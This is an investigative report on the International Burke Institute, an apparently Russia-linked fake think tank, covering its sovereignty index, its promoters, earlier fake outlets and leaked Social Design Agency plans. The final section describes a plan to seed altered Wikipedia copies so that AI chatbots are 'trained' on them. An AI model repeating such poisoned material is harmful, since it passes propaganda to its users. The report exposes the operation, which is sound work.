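IBI had copied nearly all the articles that OpenAI checked, so anyone who wants to use one can cite the original. But only IBI publishes the Burke Sovereignty Index, and a writer who uses its scores has to name the institute. The index was therefore IBI's best chance of being named in other people's publications. Four texts that promote or use it had appeared by mid-September 2026: two articles by the same writer, an academic preprint, and an explanatory article on a business news site.

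### How IBI says it builds the index

International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026) explains the index's method in some detail. The index has seven dimensions, which are political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military sovereignty. Each has seven indicators, for a total of 49.

According to this article, the index measures the range of decisions that a state can make independently, carry out, and keep to when other countries penalize it for them. A state can import a critical resource and still score well if it has several suppliers or could replace the resource within a reasonable time. Dependence on a single supplier with no alternative counts as a weakness because the supplier can use it to apply pressure. Germany, which bought more than half of its gas from Russia before 2022, is an example. The index does not measure how democratic a country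 is or whether its policies are right.

This is a reasonable thing to want to measure. The difficulty lies in turning seven very different scores into one. The usual method is a weighted sum:

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₇d₇

where S is the country's overall score, each d is its score on one dimension, and each w is the weight of that dimension. The weights add up to 1.

Small changes to the weights can reorder a ranking. Suppose country A scores 90 on three dimensions and 60 on the other four, while country B scores 72 on all seven. With equal weights, A leads by 72.9 to 72. If the index doubles the weight of just one dimension on which A scored 60, A drops to 71.25 and B overtakes it. Honest index makers also have to choose weights, but they usually publish them so that critics can try others. IBI's methodology page doesn't give enough detail for critics to do this.

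The expert assessments are another weak point. Even if the experts came from 50 countries, as IBI claims, about three-quarters of the nearly 200 countries in the ranking had no local expert.

### Why the United States comes first

OpenAI wrote that the operation promoted the index to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries, and Brandt used almost the same words in her analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The hostility to Western countries is in what IBI and its promoters wrote about the scores. The top of the ranking hardly fits OpenAI's description, since it puts the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth.

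Meta found that the operators cited the index to argue that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. This argument is stronger with the United States at the top of the index, because a country that takes sovereignty from its allies should have a lot of its own. None of the top four countries is in the European Union, and the United States is the only one of them in NATO.

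The country reports make the same argument more bluntly. OpenAI found that they focused especially on critics of Russia's war on Ukraine, such as France, Germany and the European Union. The report on Germany calls for "real military sovereignty" instead of reliance on American bases, and for politicians loyal to the German people rather than to "corporate boards of directors in New York". A comparison of Slovakia and Italy calls them "Hostage-Countries" of the EU. The report on France blames the country's decline on a president who came from the Rothschild bank.

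The Rothschild banker who sells off a nation and the New York boardroom that controls its politicians are stock images of antisemitic conspiracy theories, even though Emmanuel Macron did work for Rothschild and plenty of Germans complain about foreign shareholders. It would be odd for an institute in Tel Aviv to publish both.

The United States draws criticism even though it ranks first for sovereignty. In another report that OpenAI quotes, the writer describes Donald Trump arriving in Beijing with the world's highest score and leaving after "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". Because a country in first place can only fall, IBI could present any concession by an American president as the start of a decline.

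Fourth place may also have been more useful to Russia than first, because most Western readers would have distrusted a ranking with Russia at the top. A ranking led by the United States and Switzerland looks impartial. This is a guess, and no published document shows that anyone chose Russia's position for this reason.

The definition of sovereignty suits Russia too, at least as International Business Times explains it. It favours a government that can stick to a decision, right or wrong, despite penalties imposed by others, as Russia has done under sanctions since 2022. It also treats reliance on a single ally as a weakness, whatever the country's reasons for wanting that ally. Poland and the Baltic states joined NATO largely because they feared Russia, and an index of this kind could give them lower scores for joining.

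An honest researcher could still have chosen this definition and ranked Russia fourth, since Russia has nuclear weapons, exports energy and grain, and has its own search engine and social networks. Outsiders would need the weights and the experts' answers to find out whether somebody adjusted the formula to produce that rank.

### Two articles by an IBI expert

Rachel Avraham, an Israel-based journalist, wrote the opinion article in the Jewish Exponent, a Philadelphia newspaper. Near the beginning, she says she is writing "as an expert of the International Burke Institute". The newspaper labelled the article as opinion, so readers knew that it was an argument and that she had an interest in it.

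Avraham argues that states with equal legal status differ greatly in their real independence. She writes that IBI's teams had been working on the index for the past year and would present the full list of United Nations members "this December". She must have meant December 2025, because a score from the index was in print by March 2026. If the teams had been working for a year, they started before IBI became a registered nonprofit in July 2025, and probably before its domain was registered that February. This is possible, since people often start a project before they found an organisation for it.

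The article contains no scores and does not mention Russia. It is mainly an advertisement for the ranking, which Avraham promises will confront governments with "measurable realities". She also writes that she works with governments on strengthening their sovereignty, but does not name any.

The author's note below the article describes Avraham as a news editor at the English-language website of Channel 2 News and doesn't mention IBI. Israel's Channel 2 closed in 2017, so the newspaper had probably reused an old note, which would explain the omission.

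Avraham's second article, *Greece vs. England*, was published in March 2026 on Foreign Policy Blogs, a website for commentary on international affairs. It is not labelled as opinion or paid content. This time, neither the text nor the biography below it mentions that she had called herself an IBI expert. The biography describes her as the chief executive of the Dona Gracia Center for Diplomacy and the editor of the Economic Peace Center. She introduces the index as a method "developed by the International Burke Institute", as an outside analyst might.

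In the article, Avraham presents Greece and the United Kingdom as opposite cases of partial sovereignty. Greece joined the euro and gave up control of its currency. During its debt crisis, it needed about €290 billion in loans from European institutions and the International Monetary Fund, and the lenders supervised twelve rounds of cuts and tax increases. In July 2015 more than 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, but the government accepted even stricter ones a few days later. The United Kingdom left the European Union and regained control of its laws but lost trade. Avraham concludes that both countries remain partly dependent and that no modern state can be completely sovereign.

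This is fairly conventional and much milder than IBI's country reports. The first half could support the claim that countries lose their sovereignty to the European Union, but the second half is about the costs of leaving it. Like the newspaper article, it does not mention Russia.

The index adds almost nothing to Avraham's argument. She uses the name Burke more than ten times but gives only one score, about 77 out of 100 for the United Kingdom's political sovereignty, and none for Greece. Her other figures cover deficits, loans, votes and trade. The index benefited more than the article did, because the article showed an apparently independent analyst using it.

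The missing disclosure matters because a reader who saw only *Greece vs. England* could not have known that its author had described herself as one of the institute's experts a few months earlier. Avraham may have stopped working with IBI by then, or the website may attach the same biography to everything she writes. Either would make the omission more excusable, but if she was still connected to IBI, readers were missing a relevant fact.

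The full title of Avraham's article, "Greece vs. England: The Burke Paradox of Partial Sovereignty", also resembles the title of IBI's comparison of Slovakia and Italy, "The paradoxes of the Sovereignty of the Hostage-Countries". Both compare two countries and find a paradox. Her article may have started as one of IBI's comparisons, or she may have adopted a format she knew from the institute.

Neither article shows that Avraham knew of a Russian link or that anyone paid her to write it. She published both under her own name, months before OpenAI exposed the operation.

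### The preprint

*The Sovereignty Gap* (2026) appeared on 15 May as a preprint, a research paper posted online before other specialists have reviewed it. It was posted on the preprint server of the American Political Science Association, the main professional body for political scientists in the United States. According to a notice on the page, the paper had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted. The association does not necessarily agree with papers on its server.

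According to its abstract, the paper "introduces the Burke Sovereignty Index" and uses Libya in 2011, Iran, the United States and China as case studies. It also applies the index to military cost-sharing within NATO and to American regional partnerships. Its main finding is that military and economic strength cannot keep a country independent while its education, supply chains, political unity and control over information are declining. Many Western strategists would agree, and the finding is not evidence of a Russian author.

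The abstract claims far less for the scores than IBI's promoters did. It calls them "heuristic estimates", meaning rough guides, not "cardinally measured quantities". On a cardinal scale such as temperature, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30. If the index is not cardinal, a ten-point gap in military sovereignty cannot be assumed to equal a ten-point gap in cultural sovereignty. This makes it hard to justify adding the two together, as an overall ranking normally requires. Many respectable indices have the same problem, but IBI's is also presented as showing how independent each country really is.

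The abstract also describes the pilot scores as illustrative and states that nobody outside the project has replicated them. *Greece vs. England* gives no such warning about the United Kingdom's score of 77, which Avraham calls a strong indicator of constitutional independence.

The word "introduces" may indicate that the paper is connected to IBI. Avraham had already announced the index in 2025 and quoted a score from it in March, so someone who introduces it in May appears to be writing as one of its makers, or at least on their behalf. But academics use the word loosely in abstracts, and it may only mean that the paper presents the index to political scientists for the first time.

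### Papers by invented authors

Meta and Brandt describe the fabricated papers slightly differently. Brandt wrote that the operators "attempted to seed" them on academic platforms, which leaves open whether any platform accepted them. Meta wrote that the operators attempted to launder the operation's narratives into academia by seeding the papers, which suggests that at least some got onto a platform. Meta does not say how many did, how long they stayed up or whether anyone cited them.

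Platforms that host research papers are an easy target because they exist to get research out quickly. A journal may take months to review a paper, while a hosting platform typically does only a basic check before publishing it. The paper gets a permanent address, and search engines can list it next to serious work. A student who finds it there may cite it in a thesis.

*The Sovereignty Gap* may have been one of these papers, but the evidence is inconclusive. It appeared on a genuine academic platform, promoted the operation's index, and dates from the first half of 2026, the main period that Meta's report covers. But Meta named no papers, authors or platforms, and did not say that the fabricated papers used the index. A real scholar who had met somebody from IBI, or had only read its website, could have written the same abstract in good faith. Calling the preprint a fabrication on this evidence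 could therefore mean wrongly claiming that a real person was invented.

Meta could settle the matter by publishing the titles it found. The index has the same weaknesses whoever wrote the paper.

### An article published after the exposure

The International Business Times article is dated 14 September 2026, twenty days after OpenAI published its findings. By then Fortune, Le Monde and The Jerusalem Post had covered the story. Yet the article opens by describing IBI simply as the developer of the index, and it links to the index on the institute's website.

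The page labels the article "Contributor Content" and credits it to Matthew Edwards with the words "Created by" instead of a staff reporter's usual byline. The illustration is marked as AI-generated, and the page's code includes an instruction to Google News not to list the article. These details suggest that International Business Times did not regard the article as its own reporting. The label does not show whether anyone paid for the article, and nothing on the page shows that Edwards knew about the Russian link.

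A careful reader might notice the label, but someone who sees only the headline in a list of references, or a claim that International Business Times has written about the index, would not. The link also helps IBI, since search engines tend to rank a website higher when established sites link to it.

The article's restrained tone makes it more persuasive than open praise would. The article repeatedly calls the index an "attempt", explains what it does not measure, and concedes that complete self-sufficiency is virtually impossible today. A reader could conclude that a neutral writer had examined the method and found it sensible.

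Edwards drops "Sovereignty" from the name and writes "Burke Index", perhaps only for convenience. A search for other texts that use the ranking should cover both names.

OpenAI, Meta and Brandt do not mention any of the four texts, so the publishers would have had to connect them to IBI themselves. The Jewish Exponent, Foreign Policy Blogs and the political scientists' preprint server had no public warning when they published their texts. International Business Times could have found one by searching for the institute's name.

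### Citations in the press and in research

None of these four texts shows that a reporter or scholar unconnected to IBI found the index and chose to rely on it. Avraham had called herself an IBI expert, a contributor wrote the International Business Times article, and the preprint's connection to IBI is unclear. The four texts are better evidence that the index could be placed in outside publications than that people at those publications believed in it.

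Šlerka found that the index and several of IBI's studies had reached reputable media and academic texts, which is potentially more serious. VSquare also reported that real experts and media outlets had promoted the institute's content. How serious this is depends on who cited the institute. A newspaper was careless about disclosure if it printed a guest column by someone from IBI, but it failed to check a source if its own reporter used the ranking as fact.

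An academic who cites one of IBI's copied studies may be citing sound research by somebody else, and citing the original instead would fix the problem. This doesn't work for citations of IBI's index, because the index has no original.

Šlerka found that some apparent press coverage was IBI's content on websites whose names resembled those of the magazines Forbes and Rolling Stone. The English version of his investigation adds that these sites imitated the real ones. Counting the institute's media appearances therefore requires checking each site's web address as well as its name. The Insider describes a similar method in Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that publishes made-up stories on copies of well-known news sites. The resemblance does not show that the same people were responsible, since anyone can imitate a magazine.

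### The people who represented IBI

According to OpenAI, a handful of people in Israel may have been the ones who submitted articles and attended events in the institute's name. OpenAI did not name them, so its report does not show whether Avraham is one of them. It also could not determine how these people, IBI and the operators in Russia were related.

The caution is justified. These people might even have set up a small institute of their own, which operators in Russia then promoted or took over. OpenAI could see what its users typed into ChatGPT, but not conversations between people in Israel.

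VSquare's October investigation tied IBI's founders to a man suspected of spying for Russia. According to ipress.ua's translation, one founder also promoted the institute's interests among members of the Israeli parliament. These findings make it harder to believe that the founders had no connection to Russia. But a tie to a suspect does not show what each founder knew, and it is even weaker evidence about a conference speaker or contributor who never met him.

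Payment does not prove knowledge either, since the woman who admitted taking cash to promote IBI could have believed that it came from an ordinary Israeli nonprofit. The ipress.ua summary of the case does not name her, and bylines on articles about the index are not sufficient grounds for identifying her.

The main question about the people who openly spoke for the institute is what IBI told them about its founders and money. Their invitations, contracts and payment records would be much better evidence of this than their articles, but most of those documents, if they exist, are still private.

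## Two earlier sites that used real writers: the Center for Global Strategic Monitoring and Peace Data

The Center for Global Strategic Monitoring, a website that came to public notice in 2017, used experts' names without asking them. Peace Data, which Facebook exposed in 2020, hired freelance writers who thought they were working for an independent news site. IBI also mostly used names without asking, although a few people, such as Rachel Avraham, openly wrote as its experts.

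### An expert at a think tank he had never heard of

In *From Fake News to Fake Opinion* (2017), Brian Mefford writes that a colleague asked him around the beginning of that year why he belonged to the Center for Global Strategic Monitoring, or CGS Monitor. Mefford, a political consultant in Kyiv and a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had worked in foreign policy for seventeen years and had never heard of it. Its site showed his photograph and biography among its "experts". The site gave no postal address, and nobody answered when he wrote to its only email address asking for his name to be removed. It still listed him when he published his article on 1 February.

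A week later Brookings, another think tank, published *We were the victims of fake news* by two of its scholars. CGS Monitor's homepage had included part of their report on open government. The two scholars wrote that Yahoo News had reported on the site's practice of putting policy experts' names on articles they had not written, and that experts had demanded the removal of their work "to no avail".

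Most of what the site published was either real research by think tanks, apparently copied without permission, or material from Russian state media and a conspiracy-theory website. But Mefford found four articles that the named experts had not written. One of them, "American Victims of Terror Demand Justice", appeared under the name of Bruce Riedel, a Middle East analyst at Brookings. It attacked the American alliance with Saudi Arabia, blamed the Saudi government for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and alleged a cover-up. Riedel confirmed that he had not written it. The site credited two more articles to Simon Henderson, a scholar of Gulf politics, and one to Jacob Olidort. Mefford says these attributions were also false but does not explain how he knew, so the evidence for them is a little weaker than for the Riedel article.

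A fifth article was real but misattributed. CGS Monitor published a piece against arms sales to Saudi Arabia by William Hartung of the Center for International Policy under Riedel's name, with a new title that would have made the original harder to find. Samad's article on IBI's site was also misattributed.

The four false articles were worse because they put invented opinions under scholars' names. IBI is not known to have done this to anyone on its expert list. The bad English in Riedel's supposed article, which complained that criminals "are being beheaded like Middle Ages", partly protected him. But CGS Monitor had also reposted several articles he had written, and a reader who found that one of those was genuine might well have trusted the false one. Mefford thought the trick would not fool a regional expert but might fool a student or a Wikipedia editor, and he linked to an example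 on Wikipedia.

### Russia or Iran

Nobody has publicly established who ran CGS Monitor, whose domain was registered anonymously in June 2015. Mefford strongly suspected Russians because the site used a lot of Russian propaganda, the false article under Riedel's name left out words such as "a" and "the" as Russian speakers often do in English, and a quarrel between Washington and Riyadh would help Russia by raising energy prices. He said Iranians also had motives and might have been involved.

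None of these reasons distinguishes Russia from Iran very well. Persian has no word for "the", so a Persian speaker could easily have made the same mistakes. That makes them a much weaker clue than the word *Svetofor* on IBI's site, which could only have come from a Slavic language. All five articles with false bylines were about Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Iran in January 2016, so Iran had at least as good a motive as Russia.

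The Russian propaganda is also poor evidence of who ran CGS Monitor. *Global Iranian Disinformation Operation* (2018), by the Israeli security company ClearSky, describes a network of at least 98 fake media outlets run from Iran since at least 2012. The outlets mainly copied articles from other websites, and one, WhatsUpPic, took an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT and deleted the references to RT. An Iranian operator could therefore have filled CGS Monitor with Russian material just because it was available and hostile to the United States.

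CGS Monitor is not on ClearSky's list, but its absence does little to rule out Iran. ClearSky listed a site only if it found a strong technical link to the network, such as a shared server or a known operator's name in the registration records, and an anonymous registration leaves fewer such links. Iran is at least as plausible a culprit as Russia, so it would be wrong to cite CGS Monitor as an established Russian precedent for IBI. The two accounts from February 2017 and ClearSky's list don't show what became of the site.

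The Brookings scholars found some comfort in how obvious the fake was. The site was full of typos, its "About Us" page had no substantive information about the supposed centre, and the only contact was an anonymous email account. They concluded that the difference between real and fake is often clear "when you look". That is true, but the domain was about twenty months old by then, and Mefford looked only because a colleague had asked him about it.

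### Writers for hire at Peace Data

On 1 September 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and 2 Pages connected to Peace Data, a website that published in English and Arabic and called itself a global news organisation. Facebook had acted on a tip from the FBI and found links to people involved in past activity by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 presidential election. Twitter attributed the site to "Russian state actors", according to Silverman (2020), in *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*. The two companies' claims differ slightly because the agency was a private company, although its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was close to the Kremlin. CNN (2020) reported that Peace Data disputed the findings and said it was independent.

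Facebook shared the network with the research firm Graphika before the announcement, so Graphika's report, *IRA Again* by Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), does not independently confirm who ran the site. It does show that the site's editors were invented. Ben Nimmo, the report's first author, also devised the Breakout Scale.

Graphika examined the portraits of six supposed staff members and concluded that a generative adversarial network, an early kind of AI image generator, had made all of them. Such programs tend to place the eyes at the same point in every picture, and the eyes lined up when Graphika overlaid the six portraits. Two of the men wore glasses whose arms met the frame differently on each side. The editor-in-chief, "Jake Sullivan", had two Facebook friends, one of whom was another invented editor.

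The people behind Peace Data at first filled the site with articles copied mostly from left-wing or anti-Western websites. They linked to the sources, and in February 2020 they asked the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International on Twitter for permission to reproduce its reporting. Eleven days later the site carried one of its reports. In March they began publishing original articles in English, and by August most of the English articles were original. From February to August the site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic.

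To get these articles, the invented editors advertised on Twitter and on websites for freelancers. In an August advertisement on Upwork, they offered a fixed $75 an article, sought at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates", and said they always agreed the themes with the author. They also approached writers directly. Business Insider (2020) interviewed an American who had received a private message on Twitter and an offer of $200 an article. Writers told Reuters that the fees arrived promptly through online money transfers, in a report carried by DispatchLIVE as *Duped by Russia, freelance writers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020).

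Graphika found no sign that the freelancers were insincere. They criticised American foreign policy, racism, the Conservative Party or big oil companies, as plenty of left-wing writers do. The deception was in who chose the subjects and why. The persona Alex Lacusta posted the articles to Facebook groups for democratic socialists and for people who wanted to leave the Democratic Party. Graphika inferred from this that the aim was to build a left-wing audience and turn it against Joe Biden. Only about 5 per cent of the English articles dealt mainly with the American election, so a freelancer who wrote about housing or Yemen would have had little reason to suspect such a plan.

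Peace Data had little success with readers. Its English Facebook Page had 198 likes, about the number of followers that IBI's Pages gathered six years later. The Arabic Page had 14,000 likes, but one post attracted more than 9,600 when an almost identical post the day before had attracted eight, which suggests that somebody had inflated the figures. A few outside websites republished Peace Data's articles. The American site Popular Resistance carried five, and Citizen Truth carried one.

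### What the writers said afterwards

Laura Walters, a journalist from New Zealand, wrote a 1,000-word article for Peace Data about Chinese political influence in her country. Another copy of the Reuters report, The Business Standard's *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*, quotes a June 2020 email in which "Alice Schultz", the invented communications manager, thanked her and marvelled at how "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)" found ways to meddle in democracies. Walters, whose article had also mentioned the Russian interference of 2016, told Reuters, "I appreciate the irony right now."

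Reuters told Walters who was probably behind the site. She then tried to contact Schultz, but the LinkedIn account had disappeared and nobody replied to her email. She described the episode to the New Zealand news site Stuff as "a funny dinner party story", but also warned that such campaigns are real and target real people.

Some of the writers agreed to be named, but others asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers, according to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2020). One, in New York, had just lost a hospitality job because of the pandemic and hoped that a column would be his break. Another had moved to London and could not find work in the mainstream press. Graphika saw writers proudly sharing their first paid article on social media. Silverman reported that a writer named Krakow had just submitted his tenth contribution when the news broke.

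A byline at Peace Data could therefore hurt the writers who had hoped it would help them. Because they had written the articles, they could not disown them as Riedel could. An editor who found such an article in a portfolio might wonder whether the writer had known, and an honest writer can't easily prove that they had not.

### How the three cases compare

The table covers people whose names or work appeared on each site, and in IBI's case only those about whom something is known.

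| | CGS Monitor | Peace Data | IBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person consent? | No, in the cases reported | Yes, but to writing for an independent news site | No, for at least five people who denied a link; some others openly represented it |
| Did the person write the text? | Sometimes; four articles were false and one was by another author | Yes, for commissioned articles | Sometimes; at least two articles had the wrong author |
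| Could the person have noticed? | Only by coming across the site | Possibly, from the editors' profiles | Only by coming across the site |
| Who found out first? | Mefford's colleague, in the earliest published account | The FBI | OpenAI, in the earliest published account that names IBI |

The Peace Data writers agreed to a fee and a byline, but their consent gave them limited protection because the editors had lied about everything that would have made them refuse. Somebody who spoke for IBI in good faith would be in much the same position. Aaronson and Polčák are more like Mefford, since none of the three agreed to anything.

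Only the Peace Data writers had a real chance to notice something was wrong before their names appeared, and it was a small one. An editor with two Facebook friends is odd, but a freelancer has no reason to count them, and in 2020 few people knew to compare the arms of a pair of glasses. Prompt payment would have reassured most people, and Walters also had an email that criticised Russia. The experts listed on CGS Monitor and IBI received no messages to examine. They would have had to search for their own names regularly, and a search for Riedel's name would have returned hundreds of genuine results.

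The experts listed on CGS Monitor and their colleagues did much to expose the site themselves, whereas Walters learned about Peace Data from Reuters, and Polčák learned about his IBI page from investigace.cz. This probably has something to do with how the investigations began. CGS Monitor was discovered through the names on its pages, while Facebook started from an FBI tip about Peace Data, and OpenAI found IBI through social media posts that promoted it.

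Peace Data could commission original articles on subjects it chose, though mostly from unknown writers, whereas IBI had famous names and respectable research but could not ask the people behind them for anything. Saving money does not fully explain why IBI copied articles instead of hiring writers. At Peace Data's rates, the 34 copied articles in OpenAI's sample would have cost between $2,550 and $6,800, and IBI's operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising alone. However, a vice-rector with 301 publications would be unlikely to write for $75. Hiring writers also increases the risk of exposure. Graphika pointed out that Peace Data's writers formed "a pool of witnesses" who could describe how the operation worked, with emails and payment records as evidence.

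### What was new in 2026

Very little about IBI's use of names was new. CGS Monitor had combined an expert list, copied research and wrong bylines about a decade earlier. Experts' names can also be misused without a foreign operation. In early 2017, a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations began receiving emails about a report on Egypt's economy that he had supposedly written for the Trump administration. He had written no such report, and he blamed an Egyptian online publication. Hiring people who do not know their real employer is an even older method, which CNN traced back to at least the Cold War.

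IBI was a more substantial institution than the two earlier sites. It was registered as an Israeli nonprofit, may have had people representing it at conferences and, by October, had a named director, while CGS Monitor had an anonymous email address. IBI also had an index whose figures other writers could cite, whereas Peace Data had articles that could be reprinted but no figures to quote.

AI had also improved since 2020, when Peace Data used it to make still portraits and had people write the articles. Graphika thought that hiring writers reduced the risk of basic language errors, like those that had made Mefford suspicious of the article under Riedel's name. By 2026 the operators promoting IBI could get fluent English from ChatGPT without hiring freelancers, and their invented analysts on Instagram spoke on video. But OpenAI's investigators could read the requests made through their accounts.

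## A leaked Russian plan for a fake think tank

Three months before OpenAI exposed IBI, journalists began to report on files leaked from the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow firm that Ilya Gambashidze heads. The files contain two plans for fake think tanks, one in a list of projects for 2026 and the other in a separate proposal for an institute in Haifa. IBI resembles both but matches the Haifa proposal much more closely.

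### The Social Design Agency and Doppelgänger

SDA runs political and public relations campaigns. Blau reported that, in its own documents, SDA claims more than 200 projects, including work on Russian elections and for the oil company Gazprom Neft. According to the US State Department, Gambashidze answers directly to Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have imposed sanctions on the firm.

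SDA is best known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that cloned news sites. USCYBERCOM's *Russian Disinformation Campaign “DoppelGänger” Unmasked* (2024) dates it to at least May 2022 and names a second Russian company, Structura National Technologies, as SDA's partner. The operators register a web address that looks like a real outlet's, copy the outlet's design and insert their own article. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes a fake page of the Israeli news site Walla whose address ended in .com.co instead of .co.il. The page falsely claimed that Israel's ambassador to Ukraine had called Ukrainian national heroes "executioners of the Jewish people".

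Readers can spot a cloned news site by checking its address, and the outlet it copies can warn them. Neither safeguard works against an invented institute, because it doesn't copy a real one, but the people it falsely lists can still complain.

### The leak

The news site Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other outlets, which published their first joint reports in May 2026. The leak contains 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, according to Baker and Bengani's Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026). The files include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

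Most of the documents do not carry SDA's logo, so the reporters needed other evidence that they were genuine. They checked old records of which servers web addresses pointed to, and confirmed that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed. Almost all had used the same Russian server address, which also appears in the files. A forger could hardly have created those records afterwards. The records are more direct evidence for the screenshots than for the planning papers, but European officials and researchers considered those papers genuine too, because their content and style resembled SDA documents disclosed in 2024.

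### The think tank in "Projects 2026"

One of the planning papers lists eight projects. *Projects 2026*, on the blog of the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky, provides an English translation. The list probably dates from 15 January 2026, because Baker and Bengani describe a planning document of that date with the same figures for Germany.

The think tank is the first project. SDA reported that it had created a website and launched the English version, and that it was still improving the design and working on concealment. German, French and Spanish versions would follow, along with accounts on Facebook and X. The firm also set monthly targets for texts:

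| Type of text | Each site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked or summarised reports from respected think tanks | 50 | 200 |
| Original publications, one per topic | 6 | 24 |
| Original reports | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 58 | 232 |

SDA's own total is 230, presumably because somebody rounded it. The plan also calls for 500 images and 300 social media posts a month.

About 86 per cent of the texts would be other people's research, which SDA wanted to rework "on topics favorable to us". Reworking existing research is much cheaper than commissioning new studies. These figures are the firm's targets, and nobody has verified that it met them. SDA depends on the Kremlin for money, so it has a good reason to promise a lot.

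### Whether the English site was IBI

IBI fits the leaked plan in several ways. By January 2026, it had an English website, it hid who was behind it, and most of its articles came from elsewhere. Its promotion on Facebook and Instagram mainly targeted France, and French was one of the languages SDA planned to add.

The details of the plan match IBI less well. SDA planned to rewrite reports to suit Russia, whereas IBI copied articles such as Samad's study of Pakistan, which is of little obvious use to Moscow. IBI also already had a registered nonprofit in Israel and an index that Rachel Avraham had advertised. SDA's entry doesn't mention the nonprofit, the index or any list of experts. The entry is short, but a firm reporting its progress would probably have included them.

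Another candidate for the think tank in the files is the supposed "World Center for Strategic Studies". Baker and Bengani found its website, which rewrites articles from established journals to emphasise Kremlin talking points. One of its main articles summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concludes that Europe faces an economic and political crisis, which the original paper does not conclude. This is almost exactly what SDA planned, although Baker and Bengani do not explicitly identify the site as the one in "Projects 2026".

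In January, SDA had not yet set up the think tank's Facebook account. If IBI's first official Facebook Page existed before then, IBI is very unlikely to be the site in the plan. Meta must know when the operators created the Pages it removed, but its report does not give the dates.

### The proposal for Haifa

The Haifa proposal is closer to what IBI became. According to Blau, SDA recognised that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" that journalists and opinion leaders could quote. It therefore proposed that Israeli citizens with degrees in politics, sociology, economics and philosophy set up and run a research institute. They would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month.

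SDA put the cost of the first six months at 8.8 million roubles, or about $125,000. This would pay for offices in Haifa, legal registration, equipment and salaries for three Israeli founders. Content and promotion would cost 3 million roubles a month. If that was on top of the 8.8 million, as Blau's account implies, the first six months would have cost 26.8 million roubles, or about $380,000 at the same exchange rate.

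IBI has a legal registration and founders in Israel, neither of which "Projects 2026" mentions. IBI claimed to be in Tel Aviv rather than Haifa, the planned location, but that is a small change to a plan. Blau, writing before IBI's exposure, found no sign in the documents that anyone had established the Haifa institute.

The date of the proposal matters more than the city, because if SDA wrote it after July 2025, IBI already existed and the firm was presumably planning something else. Blau does not date the proposal, and the budget figures alone cannot date it either. ipress.ua, summarising the October investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and Shomrim, puts the budget for the first six months at about $80,000. At 110 roubles to the dollar, roughly the rate in late November 2024, 8.8 million roubles would be $80,000. The reporters may have used the exchange rate from the time of the proposal,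 which would place it before IBI registered its domain. Or they may have left out one month of content costs, since the remaining 5.8 million roubles come to about $82,000 at Blau's rate.

### Who may be behind IBI

OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts to Russia but named no organisation. Meta has publicly linked SDA to Doppelgänger since 2022, and in its August report it describes the firm's recent campaigns at length. One of them, a network of fake news brands aimed at the European Union and Ukraine, had about 1,300 followers. Meta describes IBI elsewhere in the report and attributes it only to "actors in Russia".

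This makes SDA somewhat less likely to be responsible, because investigators who had followed the firm for four years would probably have recognised accounts or servers it had used before. But Meta also found that the people behind Doppelgänger were starting smaller campaigns with different tactics. A separate network that looked nothing like their earlier work would fit that change.

Other Russian operators also used fake research bodies. Meta found that ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, worked with a public relations firm on a campaign that presented its opinion surveys in Moldova as the work of a fictitious research institute. Another network created fake opinion research pages, and Meta had previously suspected some of its members of ties to the Internet Research Agency. A fake institute is therefore weak evidence that SDA in particular was involved.

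The introduction to Šlerka's investigation states that leaked documents show SDA "had planned influence operations as early as 2024". This refers to influence operations in general, and SDA was already running one in 2022. It does not mean that SDA was planning IBI in 2024. More relevantly, Blau and Czerny (2024) reported in September of that year that SDA planned to open an office in Israel and influence elected officials there. SDA therefore wanted a base in the country at least five months before anyone registered IBI's domain.

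On 23 October, The Insider presented the creation of IBI as part of a Kremlin-linked operation in Israel. Its article cited SDA documents about setting up supposedly independent research centres abroad, but did not say that the documents name IBI. According to ipress.ua, VSquare and its partners traced links between the institute and people connected to Russia's presidential administration. ipress.ua names the man Estonia suspects as Aleksei Martynov. On 1 December, Britské listy's *Mapování infrastruktury ovlivňování spojené s Ruskem, která stojí za "Mezinárodním Burkeho institutem"* (2026) reported that CRC's analysts had uncovered a long-running, Russia-linked influence infrastructure behind IBI.

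Together, these findings make it likely that people close to the Russian state were involved in IBI. SDA is the most plausible candidate named so far, because it had the motive, experience in Israel and a very similar plan. But the presidential administration also works with other organisations. gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, found the head of Russia's Internet Development Institute in the same leaked user directory as SDA's employees. A payment from SDA to IBI's founders, or an internal document that names the institute, would be much stronger evidence than a similar plan.

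### Chatbots as a second audience

"Projects 2026" also includes two "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia, which are in effect altered copies of Wikipedia. The German database already held more than 200,000 pages and the Armenian one more than 50,000. For each country, SDA planned to edit 100 articles a month, raise their search rankings and "train" six AI platforms on them.

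The training target is 500 a month, but SDA does not explain what it was counting. Feeding 100 articles to each of six platforms would make 600, not 500. SDA cannot retrain another company's model, and it put "training" in quotation marks, so it may have meant only exposing chatbots to the articles. The plan lists the target under the knowledge bases, not the think tank, although Baker and Bengani describe fake think tanks as part of the same effort to influence people and chatbots.

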